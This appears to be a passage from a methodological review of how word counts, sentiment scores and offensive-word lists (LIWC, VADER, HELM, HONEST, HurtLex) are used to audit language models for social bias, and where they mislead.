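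It is less clear whether the supervised models measured well-being itself. Life satisfaction correlated .59 with an index of income and education, and predictions from tweets correlated .85 with that index. When the researchers controlled for income and education, most of the links between language and well-being became much weaker. A model can therefore predict a county's life satisfaction largely by detecting how rich and educated its residents are. Campbell and Fiske warned about this failure of discriminant validity, which a high correlation does not rule out.

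Among 2,321 individual Facebook users who answered the same questions, LIWC's positive-emotion score correlated only .04 with life satisfaction. The words that misled at the county level did not show the same pattern among individuals, so Jaidka and colleagues attribute most of the county-level errors to cultural and economic differences between places. If they are right, averaging over a county's users could not remove these errors, because the regional differences in vocabulary remained.

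Some word lists do work at the county level. LIWC's negative-emotion count had the expected relationship with well-being in the same counties. *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities* also found most of the expected links between deprivation and word-based signs of depression, such as negative-emotion words, across 1,069 counties. Some researchers have replaced word lists with language models. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025) used fine-tuned models to classify about 2.6 billion tweets.

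### Words with several meanings

*Choosing the Right Words* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) examined why word lists make mistakes. Three judges read 1,000 Facebook posts that each contained a word from LIWC's emotion lists, and decided whether the word contributed to the emotion in its sentence. They found that 67.9% of the positive words and 72.8% of the negative words did. These rates are far higher than the 27% precision that McDonnell and colleagues found for cancer patients' writing, probably because the judges accepted any contribution at all, including "happy" in "Happy New Year".

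One annotator then sorted 100 of the errors by cause. The published counts add up to 104, so they are approximate.

| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 38 | "play" in a question about playing videos on a games console |
| Wrong part of speech | 15 | "play" in an invitation to the theatre |
| Negation | 16 | "afraid" in "don't be afraid to fail" |
| A wish | 6 | "happy" in a wish that everyone could be happy |
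| Wrong match for a stem | 5 | "number", which matches the stem *numb-* |
| Other | 24 | Sarcasm, memes, posts in other languages |

About half of the errors came from words with more than one meaning or part of speech. In an audit, such errors can easily be more common for one group than another. If older users ask a chatbot how to stream films, the replies will often contain "press play", and a list that treats "play" as positive will make the chatbot seem more cheerful with older people. If one group asks for more help with statistics, a list with the stem *numb-* will count every "number" as a negative emotion word.

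Schwartz and colleagues removed the most ambiguous words from the lists. Precision rose from 70.4% to 77.3%, but fewer than half of the original matches remained, and removing more words did not help. Even with higher precision, the shorter lists could distort the gap between groups more than the original lists if the remaining errors fall mostly on one group.

### Negation and quotation

A plain word count ignores negation. The reply "There is no reason to feel ashamed or guilty" contains two negative words but is meant to comfort. If a chatbot offers this kind of reassurance to one group more often, perhaps because its members more often describe being bullied, the count will make the chatbot seem harsher toward that group.

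Negation may also affect positive and negative lists differently. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, observe that companies often report bad news with negated positive words ("did not benefit") but rarely report good news with negated negative ones ("not downgraded"). A count of positive words can therefore go up when the news is bad. For their own positive list, they ignored any positive word that came within three words after "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody". Such a rule doesn't handle wishes or negation further away in the sentence.

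Some word lists count negations as negative in tone. Loughran and McDonald (2015), in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, found that "not" and "no" made up over 45% of the words that a program called Diction counted as pessimistic in company reports. With such a list, a chatbot that often tells users "no, that's not a problem" would score as pessimistic.

Quotation causes a similar error, because a writer can repeat an insult in order to reject it. The reply "It is false and cruel to call refugees parasites" contains at least three negative words, all used to defend refugees. Prompts about a persecuted group will probably produce more sentences like this, since an honest account of persecution has to describe what the persecutors said. A model could then get a worse score for the group it defends more often. Deleting everything inside quotation marks would not solve the problem,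 because the reply about refugees repeats the insult without them.

### Topic words

A word list made for one subject can misclassify many words in another. Loughran and McDonald applied Harvard's list of negative words, developed for psychology and sociology, to 50,115 annual reports by American companies. They estimated that 73.8% of the words counted as negative were not negative in a financial context. The list includes "tax", "cost", "capital", "board" and "liability", as well as "vice", which usually appears in these reports as part of "vice president".

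Many words on the Harvard negative list appear in nearly every annual report, where they mostly add noise and make real differences in tone harder to detect. Industry-specific words are a more serious problem because they create false differences. "Mine" was the most common Harvard negative word in the reports of coal and precious-metal companies, and it made up more than a quarter of the negative count in one mining company's 1999 report. "Cancer" ranked tenth for drug companies, and "crude" ranked seventh for oil companies. Someone who used this list to compare industries could wrongly conclude that drug companies are pessimistic because their reports name the diseases they treat.

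Loughran and McDonald made a replacement list of 2,337 words that are usually negative in finance. Companies that used more of these words in their reports tended to have lower stock returns in the days after filing, while the Harvard list showed no such pattern. But the correlation with returns was only −.021 for the new list, compared with −.004 for the Harvard list. This is weak evidence that the new list measures tone well, since many other things affect stock prices. The examples of "mine" and "cancer" are more convincing because they show directly which words inflated the scores.

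A chatbot audit would have the same problem if the women in a sample asked more about cancer screening and the men asked more about gym routines.

Positive words can also reflect a text's topic. When Jaidka and colleagues split LIWC's positive words by subject, words about work, such as "award" and "success", had a correlation of .33 with a county's life satisfaction, while words about social life, such as "love" and "trust", had a correlation of −.32. The positive-emotion score combines both kinds of words, so two groups could have the same score for different reasons.

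### Dialect

People also use the same words differently. Swear words can express anger, but friends also use them for emphasis. In one of Schwartz and colleagues' examples, "damn" introduces praise for a meal. Jaidka and colleagues point out that some words that look racist or sexist on a list can be friendly within a community, and that some spellings in their data are typical of African American English. Counting every use of such words as offensive will produce a higher false-positive rate for people who use them in a friendly way.

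*Same Sentence, Different Construct* offers some evidence that differences in false alarms between groups come from reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves. The test set contained such slurs for only some of the groups, and the differences largely disappeared when researchers tested identical sentences about each group.

Word scores can reflect the dialect and viewpoint of the people who assign them. LabMT's raters gave "conservative" a negative score, and Jaidka and colleagues suggest this may be because online raters tend to be young, educated and from liberal cities. They also found that "taxes" and "mortgage" have negative scores but are more common in richer counties, where more people own homes.

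In an audit, dialect matters most if the chatbot adapts to its users, replying formally to formal messages and casually to casual ones. "Damn, that's a great score" is then a friendly reply, but it adds to the negative word count if "damn" is on the list. If one group writes more casually than the other, the count will make the chatbot look more hostile to that group when it is only matching their style.

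### A few frequent words

A few common words usually dominate the score from a long word list, so an error in one of them can matter more than errors in hundreds of rare words. The Harvard list had 4,187 entries in the version that Loughran and McDonald used, but the 30 most frequent made up 59% of all matches. "Loss" appeared 1.79 million times in the annual reports and "aggravates" 10 times. Loughran and McDonald reduced the problem by giving common words less weight, and their own list and the Harvard list then generally gave similar results.

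A single misclassified word can distort a word count. Back, Küfner and Egloff (2010) used LIWC to analyse messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers on the day of the September 11 attacks, and reported that anger rose steadily from morning to night. Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched the messages and found 16,624 anger words. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) came from nearly identical messages to one pager. The messages were automated requests to reboot a machine, each marked "CRITICAL", which LIWC counted as anger.

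The timing of these messages made the error worse. They began shortly before noon and soon reached about 550 an hour, while the total number of messages fell during the afternoon. The computer therefore sent a growing share of all messages, which raised the anger score. When Pury removed the reboot messages, the correlation between anger and time of day fell from .84 to .20. The remaining messages still contained about twice as many anger words after the first attack as before it, but the steady rise over the rest of the day had almost disappeared. The original researchers accepted that their study was seriously flawed, according to Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*.

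Chatbots produce repeated text too. A company might program its chatbot to add the same notice about crisis helplines whenever a user mentions depression. If the notice contains "crisis", "suicide" and "harm", each copy adds three negative words to the count. A group whose members mention depression more often will seem to get more negative replies, even if everything else the chatbot writes to them is kind. Pury recommends reading samples of each counted word in context and looking for repeated false positives, which would quickly reveal a notice like this.

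### When two groups' prompts bring up different topics

A list can make exactly the same errors for both groups on every topic and still make unequal errors overall. Suppose that it wrongly flags 3% of respectful replies about careers and 13% of respectful replies about health, whoever the user is. Among the respectful replies, 20% of those to group A and 70% of those to group B are about health, and the rest are about careers. The overall false-positive rates are then

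f for A = 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 13% = 5%

f for B = 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 13% = 10%

These rates reversed the gap in the first example. The list has no error specific to either group, so the reversal comes entirely from what the two groups talked about.

The simplest remedy is to compare replies within each topic. In this example, the list's errors are the same for both groups within careers and within health, so the gap within each topic would keep its true sign. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports sentiment by subject area for the model Qwen-2.5-7B-instruct and lists the nouns and adjectives that differ most between replies to lower-status and higher-status users. Readers can then see whether a gap in sentiment goes along with a difference in subject matter.

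Giving the model identical prompts for both groups also helps, but the topics may still differ. If an auditor asks for a story about a nurse named Maria and another about a nurse named James, the model may write about illness in one and promotion in the other. Comparing only stories on the same topic would then hide this difference, which could itself be a form of bias. It is better to report separately how often each topic came up for each group and how tone differed between the groups within each topic.

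## Can counting gendered words and group names measure representation?

Word counts should work best when the construct is close to the words themselves. An auditor who wants to know how often a model writes about women can count "she", "her" and "woman" without inferring an attitude from them. Counts like these agree well with human readers' judgments. But calling a difference in mentions "bias" also requires assumptions about how often the model should mention each group and whether the result holds outside the test.

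### Gendered words in BOLD

For *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) took 23,679 sentence openings of six to nine words from English Wikipedia, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". The openings covered professions, male and female actors, four American racial groups, religions and political ideologies. Three early language models (GPT-2, BERT and CTRL) completed the sentences, and the researchers compared the results with the original Wikipedia text.

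For the profession prompts, the simplest score for whether a text comes across as male or female uses nine male words ("he", "him", "his", "himself", "man", "men", "he's", "boy" and "boys") and nine female counterparts. A text with more male words than female ones counts as male, and a text with neither counts as neutral.

Two other metrics, Gender-Max and Gender-Wavg, use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words according to the contexts people use them in. Both metrics score each word in a text by how far it leans towards "she" or "he". Gender-Max then takes the score of the most strongly gendered word, while Gender-Wavg takes an average that gives strongly gendered words more weight.

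The word count labelled 127 of GPT-2's science and technology texts male and 17 female, but 31 of its healthcare texts male and 52 female. Across all professions and sources, it labelled only about 5% of texts male or female.

With so few gendered texts, the conclusions depend on the choice of score. Wikipedia's sentences about science and technology included 54 male and 6 female texts. GPT-2 produced a larger gap between male and female texts than Wikipedia (110 against 48) but a smaller ratio of male to female (7.5 against 9). For BERT's texts about arts and entertainment, which gender was more common also depended on the score. The word count classified 104 texts as male and 68 as female, while Gender-Max classified 133 as male and 153 as female.

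### How well the scores matched readers

To check the scores, Dhamala and colleagues had at least three crowd workers label each text in their samples, and kept the majority label. They checked the gender scores on 1,020 profession texts. They also checked VADER on 1,960 texts about actors, treating scores of 0.5 or more as positive and −0.5 or less as negative.

| Score | Correlation with readers | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
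|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered-word count | .88 | 85% | 82% for female texts, 83% for male |
| Gender-Max | .91 | 91% | 97% for female, 94% for male |
| Gender-Wavg | .92 | 89% | 93% for female, 91% for male |
| VADER | .52 | 81% | 56% for positive, 53% for negative |

When the word count labelled a text male or female, readers agreed at least 96% of the time. Its main error was missing gendered texts, probably because its list lacks words like "actress", "mother" and "king". But it missed male and female texts at almost the same rate, so these errors should slightly shrink a gap between the numbers of male and female texts without reversing it.

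VADER's 81% accuracy was only about five points higher than a program would get by answering "neutral" every time. The published figures imply that about 76% of the sentiment sample was neutral, 19% positive and 5% negative. VADER therefore performed less well than the closeness of its score to the word count's 85% suggests.

The problem is clearer with negative labels, which are rare and matter most to an auditor looking for hostile text. Readers considered roughly 100 of the 1,960 texts negative. VADER found about 53 of them but also labelled about 61 other texts negative, so more than half of its negative labels were wrong.

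The two correlations, .88 and .52, aren't quite comparable. Readers labeled about 79% of the texts in the gender sample as male or female, far more than in the full set, and a sample with many clear cases tends to produce a higher correlation. But the word count also had much higher sensitivity for gender, and sensitivity doesn't depend directly on how common each label is.

VADER's errors also make one of the study's findings hard to interpret. VADER labelled 6.9% of the texts about male actors negative, compared with 4.7% of those about female actors, and Dhamala and colleagues read this as a bias against men. A false-positive rate about 2.3 percentage points higher for men would be enough to produce this gap. The rate could be higher for men if their films more often have words like "war" or "killer" in their titles. The published error rates combine men and women, so they don't show whether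 the false-positive rates differ.

### Two count-based measures in HELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a large benchmark that also measures bias by counting. The paper defines social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice", which is much closer to a word count than most definitions are. HELM uses two measures of bias.

Demographic representation compares how often a model mentions different groups. The auditor counts the words for each group across all of the model's texts and converts the counts to shares:

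share of group i = words for group i / words for all groups

The score is half the total distance between these shares and a set of reference shares:

demographic representation = ½ × Σ |share of group i − reference share of group i|

HELM's own example has four short texts with five male words and two female ones. The reference share is one half for each gender, so the score is

½ × (|5/7 − 1/2| + |2/7 − 1/2|) = 0.214

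Zero means equal mentions. The maximum is 0.5 for two groups and 0.667 for three.

Stereotypical association repeats the calculation using only texts containing a particular word, such as "mathematician", and averages the scores over a long list of professions or adjectives. In the example, the texts that mention a mathematician contain three male words and one female word, which gives a score of 0.25. *CLEVA* (2023), a Chinese evaluation platform, adopted both measures.

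The "stereotypical association" score doesn't distinguish a stereotype from its reverse, because the distances in its formula have no direction. A model whose mathematicians are all men and whose nurses are all women gets the same score as a model whose mathematicians are all women and whose nurses are all men. The score also counts gendered words that don't refer to the mathematician. "The mathematician thanked his wife and her sisters" contains one male word ("his") and two female words ("her" and "sisters"), since "wife" isn't on the word list.

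Small counts also inflate the score. A model that chose each gendered word by tossing a fair coin would score about 0.04 on average with 100 gendered words, but about 0.19 with four, which is not far below the 0.25 in HELM's example. A model can therefore look biased by chance on professions it rarely mentions. Averaging over many such professions doesn't remove the problem, because the scores are never negative and so can't cancel out.

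"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) warns that counts of gendered words and group names can be brittle. It singles out marking, where people mention gender only when it seems unusual. A writer may say "male nurse" for a man but just "nurse" for a woman. Each "male nurse" then adds a male word to the count, although the phrase treats men as the exception.

HELM's published list of female words contains "femen" where the male list has "males", apparently a slip for "females". For race, HELM counts surnames: 20 Asian, 16 Hispanic and 20 white. It has no list for Black people, and its white list includes "Williams" and "Jackson", which are also common surnames among Black Americans. A text about Jesse Jackson would count as a mention of a white person, and a text about the city of Santa Cruz as a mention of a Hispanic one. Surnames indicate race much less reliably than pronouns indicate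 gender, so the evidence for counting pronouns doesn't support counting surnames.

### What should the shares be?

HELM's formula works with any reference shares, but HELM uses equal ones. This choice is a value judgement about what a model should write, and it suits some tasks better than others. If a user asks for a story about a doctor and doesn't mention gender, it is reasonable to want women in about half of the stories. But HELM also applies the measure to news summaries, and an accurate summary of an article about a male footballer has to use "he".

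An equal share of words is also different from an equal share of people. Suppose a model writes one story about a man, using 20 male pronouns, and five stories about women, using three female pronouns in each. The count is 20 to 15 in favour of men, although women are the subject of five of the six stories.

Texts without gendered words don't affect the count. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, cites earlier work by Gillespie, who found that leading models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided giving an ambiguous character a gender. If a model does this in 95 of 100 stories and writes "he" in the other five, HELM's measure gives it the worst possible score.

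Exact equality is a strange target, even when equal shares make sense, because a model can miss it without favouring either gender. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) counts an occupation as equally represented only if exactly 12 of its 24 stories have a female character and 12 have a male one. After a mitigation step, Claude achieved this in 21 of 25 occupations. A model that chose each character's gender by tossing a fair coin would achieve it in only about four of the 25 (16%), so the test rewards deliberate balancing.

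Auditors can instead compare a model's output with the workforce or with people's stereotypes. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) did both, asking ten models for 75 story openings about each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in five. All ten models wrote about fewer men than either American employment figures or people's ratings of the occupations would suggest.

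When Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of men in each model's stories, however, every ranking was closer to the stereotype ratings than to the employment figures. A model can therefore over-represent women overall and still follow stereotypes about which jobs suit them, but a single total would show only the over-representation. GPT-2 XL, an older model, had men in 82% of its stories, so the male skew that Dhamala and colleagues found in early models is a poor guide to later ones.

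Chen and colleagues counted names rather than pronouns because pronouns can refer to characters other than the main one and some stories were in the first person. Their name classifier agreed with manual labels for 98.77% of 3,000 sampled stories. Counting names is a better way to count main characters than counting pronouns, but it doesn't establish what share of them each group should have.

Films give another baseline. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) cites a study of films from several countries in which women were 15.7% of doctors and 5.9% of professors. If 30% of a model's fictional doctors were women, the model would under-represent women by 20 percentage points compared with an equal share, but over-represent them by 14 points compared with these films. Because the same count can lead to opposite conclusions, an auditor should choose the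 baseline before seeing the results and report the raw shares as well.

### From mentions to bias

Even with an agreed baseline, a count describes only the texts the auditor collected, while people usually want to know whether the model is biased when they use it. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, examined whether a common short test of gender bias predicts what models do in longer, more realistic tasks, which they call RUTEd ("Realistic Use and Tangible Effects") evaluations.

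The short test gives a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and records how likely the next word is to come from a list of male words and from a list of female words. The researchers used 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For the realistic tasks, models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to work in the occupation, a profile of an imaginary product user, and a paragraph for someone learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation and task. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and the researchers excluded texts with no gendered pronouns.

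They summarised the results with three standard metrics. Neutrality is the average absolute difference between the male and female shares. Skew is the average male share minus the average female share. Stereotype is the average share of texts that fit the occupation's majority gender minus the share that don't. Three imaginary models, each writing about one nurse-like and one carpenter-like occupation, show how much these metrics differ.

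| Female share for nurses | Female share for carpenters | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

All three models have the same neutrality score, although the first follows stereotypes, the second reverses them and the third mostly writes about women. HELM's stereotypical association metric has the same limitation.

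Lum and colleagues tested nine models: three sizes of Llama-2, four sizes of Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B. They couldn't get next-word probabilities for the last two, so the comparison with the short test covers seven. They ranked those seven by score on the short test and on each realistic task, then correlated the rankings.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
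| Bedtime stories | −.07 | .57 | .36 |
| User profiles | −.25 | .54 | −.36 |
| English exercises | .18 | −.39 | .54 |

The correlations average .12, and none is statistically significant. The realistic tasks didn't predict one another well either, with average correlations of .04 to .18. A model that wrote about men and women equally in bedtime stories might not do so in user profiles.

This is weaker evidence against the short test than it sounds. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about .79 to be significant, so the study would probably miss a moderate relationship. Lum and colleagues conclude only that there "may not yet be evidence to justify standard benchmarks as reliable proxies". That seems right, since anyone who wants to use a short test as a proxy should have to show that it works.

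They also checked whether the same model was rated "least biased" on the short test and the realistic tasks. This never happened in nine comparisons across the seven models, but random choices would also produce no matches about a quarter of the time. The check treats the most negative skew as the least biased, so a model that writes only about women would be rated the least biased.

The short test did better at ranking occupations within a model. When the researchers averaged over ten wordings of each prompt, the Llama-2 models' skew on the short test correlated .33 to .66 with their skew on the realistic tasks. For the stereotype metric, the correlations were .67 to .89 for user profiles and .68 to .82 for English exercises, but −.20 to −.65 for bedtime stories. So the short test can give some idea of which occupations a model associates with men, but is much less useful for choosing between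 models.

All of these tests measure who appears in a text, not how the text portrays them. A model could use "he" and "she" equally often and still portray men and women differently. *Neutrality Bites* cites a study by Lucy and Bamman, which found that GPT-3's stories described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power.

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, tried to measure portrayal more directly by counting other words in bedtime stories. They asked 16 models for stories for a daughter or a son and kept 62,873 stories. Stories for sons contained 3.7% fewer family words, a small but statistically significant difference. Three people then compared 50 matched pairs of stories. The raters mostly agreed about which story in each pair emphasized family more, but their ratings correlated only .12 with the difference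 in family words.

This is far below the .87 that Pennebaker and Francis found for family words in students' essays, probably because the stories were short and similar to each other. Family words appeared about five times per 1,000 words, or once in a 200-word story, so a single "home" or "cousin" could decide which story had more. Counting career words was even less useful, since they appeared only 320 times in the whole collection and twice in the stories that people rated. The correlation was higher for words about caring and warmth, at .67, but only .25 for words about agency. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore interpret their counts mainly as differences in vocabulary, not as measures of what the characters do or what opportunities they have.

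## Do sentiment scores and lists of offensive words show how a text treats a group?

Counting "she" and "he" shows who appears in a text. To find out how the text treats them, auditors often score its sentiment with VADER or check it against a list of offensive words. VADER's scores agree moderately well with human judgments of how a sentence makes someone look, but less well when the sentence is about a job. Lists of offensive words do worse, because much contempt contains no slur and many listed words also have harmless uses.

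### Sentiment and regard

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, introduced the term "regard" for how well or badly a text makes a group look. In their examples, XYZ stands for a member of any group. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard.

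To measure how closely sentiment and regard are related, the researchers had early language models complete prompts about women, men, Black people, White people, gay people and straight people. Half of the prompts were about respect ("XYZ was known for") and half about occupation ("XYZ worked as"). Three people rated the sentiment and regard of 360 completions without seeing the group's name. The researchers kept the 302 texts that a majority rated positive, neutral or negative, and calculated rank correlations.

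| Comparison | Respect prompts | Occupation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| VADER and human sentiment | .78 | .71 |
| Human sentiment and human regard | .95 | .70 |
| VADER and human regard | .69 | .54 |

The correlation between VADER and human sentiment shows instrument error, or how often VADER misjudges what it was built to measure. The correlation between human sentiment and human regard shows construct mismatch, which would remain even if VADER were perfect. The bottom row combines the two. If instrument error and construct mismatch are unrelated, each value in that row should roughly equal the product of the two values above it, which is .74 for respect and .50 for occupation. The observed values, .69 and .54, are close.

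A better sentiment scorer would therefore help much more with some texts than with others. A perfect scorer could raise the correlation between sentiment and regard from .69 to .95 for the respect prompts, but only to .70 for the occupation prompts. Sentences about jobs tend to use neutral words, and readers judge them by what they know about the job. When Sheng and colleagues ran "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" through two sentiment programs, both rated it neutral.

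These correlations are probably somewhat higher than they would be for ordinary model output. The researchers chose equal numbers of texts that VADER scored as positive and negative, which left out the neutral ones. The same people also rated both sentiment and regard, which tends to make the two ratings agree. Because the raters couldn't see the group's name, they couldn't recognise stereotypes phrased as praise, so even these human ratings of regard miss part of how a text treats a group.

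Sheng and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict regard and applied it to thousands of GPT-2 completions. Groups differed more in negative regard than in negative sentiment, so the researchers concluded that sentiment scores may underestimate bias. This is plausible, but the classifier was trained on only 212 texts and classified just under 80% of 30 test texts correctly. With so few test texts, its true accuracy could be from about 60% to 90%, and nobody checked whether it made the same errors for each group.

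### Different tools, opposite conclusions

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, show that a result can depend on the scorer. They had GPT-2 complete BOLD's sentence openings about male and female actors, then divided the average score for women by the average for men. The ratio was 1.03 with VADER, slightly favouring women, and 0.94 with DistilBERT, a neural classifier, slightly favouring men.

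The paper reports no confidence intervals, so both ratios could differ from 1 only by chance. It is also unclear what the neural classifier measured, because the paper describes it as trained for sentiment on SQuAD, which is a reading-comprehension dataset.

The results for GPT-3, a larger model, are more striking. The researchers used two sets of prompts and tested each under four settings, varying the length and randomness of the completions. The table gives the range of female-to-male ratios across the four settings. For toxicity, a ratio above 1 means the texts about women were more toxic.

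| Score | BOLD prompts | HONEST prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, VADER | 1.19 to 1.27 | 0.98 to 1.07 |
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.17 to 1.39 |
| Regard | 1.01 to 1.04 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Toxicity, Detoxify | 1.60 to 1.83 | 1.22 to 1.88 |
| Toxicity, Perspective | 0.83 to 0.85 | 1.29 to 1.41 |

On the BOLD prompts, an auditor would conclude that GPT-3 is at least 60% more toxic about women if they used Detoxify, but about 16% less toxic if they used Perspective. Again there are no confidence intervals, and Akyürek and colleagues left the column for human ratings empty. But each tool gave similar ratios on BOLD in all four settings, so random variation between completions probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

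Ratios are also a poor way to compare VADER scores. Averages of 0.05 and 0.04 give the same ratio, 1.25, as averages of 0.50 and 0.40. If one average is negative, the ratio is meaningless. The researchers also scored each prompt together with its completion. BOLD's prompts about women and men are taken from different Wikipedia sentences, so part of the ratio may come from Wikipedia's writers and not from GPT-3.

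### How HONEST works

The best-known bias metric based on a list of offensive words is HONEST, which Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, designed for six languages. An auditor computes it in four steps:

1. Combine 28 terms for people (14 female and 14 male, such as "the woman") with 15 phrases such as "dreams of being a". This gives 420 prompts per language.
2. Collect the model's K most likely completions of each prompt, where K is usually 1, 5 or 20.
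3. Look up the words of each completion in HurtLex, a list of hurtful words. One match is enough to flag a completion.
4. Divide the number of flagged completions by the total:

HONEST = flagged completions / (420 × K)

The English model BERT-base scored 1.19% with K = 1, which is 5 completions out of 420. Such small numbers make rankings unstable. RoBERTa-large looked slightly worse than RoBERTa-base with K = 1 (2.62% against 2.38%), a difference of one completion, but much better with K = 5 (2.33% against 5.38%).

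The length of the completions matters even more. BERT fills in a single word, but GPT-2 can add several, and each extra word is another chance to match a word on the list. If every word had an independent 1% chance of being on the list, HONEST would flag 1% of one-word completions, 18% of 20-word completions and 39% of 50-word completions. Nozza and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 scored higher partly for this reason. Later users have not always kept the length the same. For example, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports HONEST scores for completions of up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

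In *FAIRBELIEF*, Setzu, Marchiori Manerba and colleagues (2024) computed HONEST scores for 21 models released up to 2023. The BERT and BART models scored between 1.7% and 4.6%, while the GPT-2, BLOOM, LLaMA and Vicuna models scored between 10.3% and 25.7%. Setzu and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how hurtful the models' beliefs are, but longer completions could produce the same pattern. They also found higher scores for prompts about women than about men. Length is less likely to explain that difference, because the completions being compared come from the same models. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

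### What HurtLex catches and misses

HurtLex began as an Italian list of hate words by the linguist Tullio De Mauro. In *Hurtlex*, Bassignana, Basile and Patti expanded its 17 categories using lexical databases and translated it semi-automatically, and experts annotated the results.

The Italian list contains masculine insults such as *buffone* (clown) and *cretino* (moron) but not their feminine forms. Nozza and colleagues found more derogatory words in completions about men (12.3%) than about women (9.2%), and attributed the difference to these omissions. They argue that the omissions don't affect their conclusions, because the score can only understate the problem. That is right for the overall score but not for a comparison between men and women, because the list catches a smaller share of insults against women. The missing forms can't fully explain the difference, though, because English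 insults don't change with gender and the English BERT models also produced more derogatory words about men (6.4% against 2.8%).

HurtLex also has a category for homosexuality, so "he is gay" counts as a hurtful completion. Nozza and colleagues accept that such sentences are not necessarily hurtful, but argue that a model should not mention sexual orientation first when completing a general prompt. That may be a reasonable rule, but a completion that breaks it is not necessarily an insult.

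HONEST does not check whom a hurtful word refers to. Akyürek and colleagues found a GPT-2 completion that began with "the ladies" and then quoted someone calling a man a fool. In another, a bride was the victim of a sexual assault. The toxicity classifier Detoxify scored these texts 0.88 and 0.98 out of 1, although neither insults its subject. A word list containing "fool" would also wrongly flag the first. A model that often wrote about women as victims of violence might still worry an auditor, but that would be a different finding from hostility towards women.

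HONEST misses insults that contain no listed word. *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) includes a sentence written by one model in which every word is harmless by itself: "The demisexual was hired as a joke." (Demisexual people feel sexual attraction only after forming an emotional bond.)

### HONEST next to a toxicity classifier

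Because of such cases, the 2022 study also used Perspective to look for attacks on a person's identity. The table shows the share of each model's most likely completions that each method flagged.

| Model | HONEST | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| BERT-large | 10.1% | 14.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| BERTweet | 11.4% | 10.1% |

BERTweet, a model trained on tweets, scored worst on HONEST but tied for best on Perspective. The two methods also gave different results for which people the models treated worst. HONEST's score was most often highest for "homosexual", while Perspective's was usually highest for "demisexual". Nozza and colleagues read 13 sentences about demisexual people that Perspective had flagged and found that four were positive or neutral.

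Touileb and Nozza (2022), in *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models*, made a similar comparison for nine Danish, Norwegian and Swedish models. HurtLex flagged more words in completions about women for five models and more in completions about men for four, mostly by small margins. Perspective, which scored English translations of the sentences, rated more sentences about women as toxic for all nine. For the Norwegian model NB-BERT_Large, HurtLex's average across categories was higher for men (3.1%, compared with 2.5% for women), while Perspective flagged more sentences about women (3.1%, compared with 0.6% for men).

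HurtLex may have missed demeaning sentences about women, or Perspective may have scored sentences as more toxic because they contained words for women. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to read a random sample of sentences about each gender, including those that neither method flagged. Neither study reports such a check.

### How many flagged posts are hateful?

Researchers have tested hate lexicons more directly on social media posts. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (Srba, Lenzini and colleagues, 2021) states that a narrow list of slurs can have high precision but will miss all hate speech that contains no slur. It also describes a 2017 study by Davidson and colleagues, in which annotators judged only a small percentage of the posts flagged by a lexicon to be hate speech.

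Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, say that the false-positive rate in that study was as high as 76% when the lexicon was used to separate hate speech from other offensive language. If this means 76% of the flagged posts, the lexicon's precision was as low as 24%. Many of the false positives were still offensive, so the same list would do much better as a measure of offensive language. An auditor therefore has to decide whether a list is meant to measure hatred of a group or crude language before calculating its precision.

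Many words on these lists are ambiguous even when the construct being measured stays the same. Franzese and colleagues combined nine lists, including HurtLex, and reduced them to 6,696 different words. According to the labels in Wiktionary, an online dictionary, at least 2,503 of these (37%) had both an offensive and a neutral meaning, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". When a language model classified the same definitions, only 522 words (8%) had both, so the true share is uncertain.

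Precision may be higher for HONEST than for social media posts or free-form chatbot answers, because HONEST's prompts ask the model to describe a person. In "The woman is known as a snowflake," for example, "snowflake" is unlikely to refer to the weather.

### Recent audits

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested HurtLex on such answers in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They asked three small chat models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, for example how the model would feel about renting a room to them. One of the models, Llama 3.1, refused to answer 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans.

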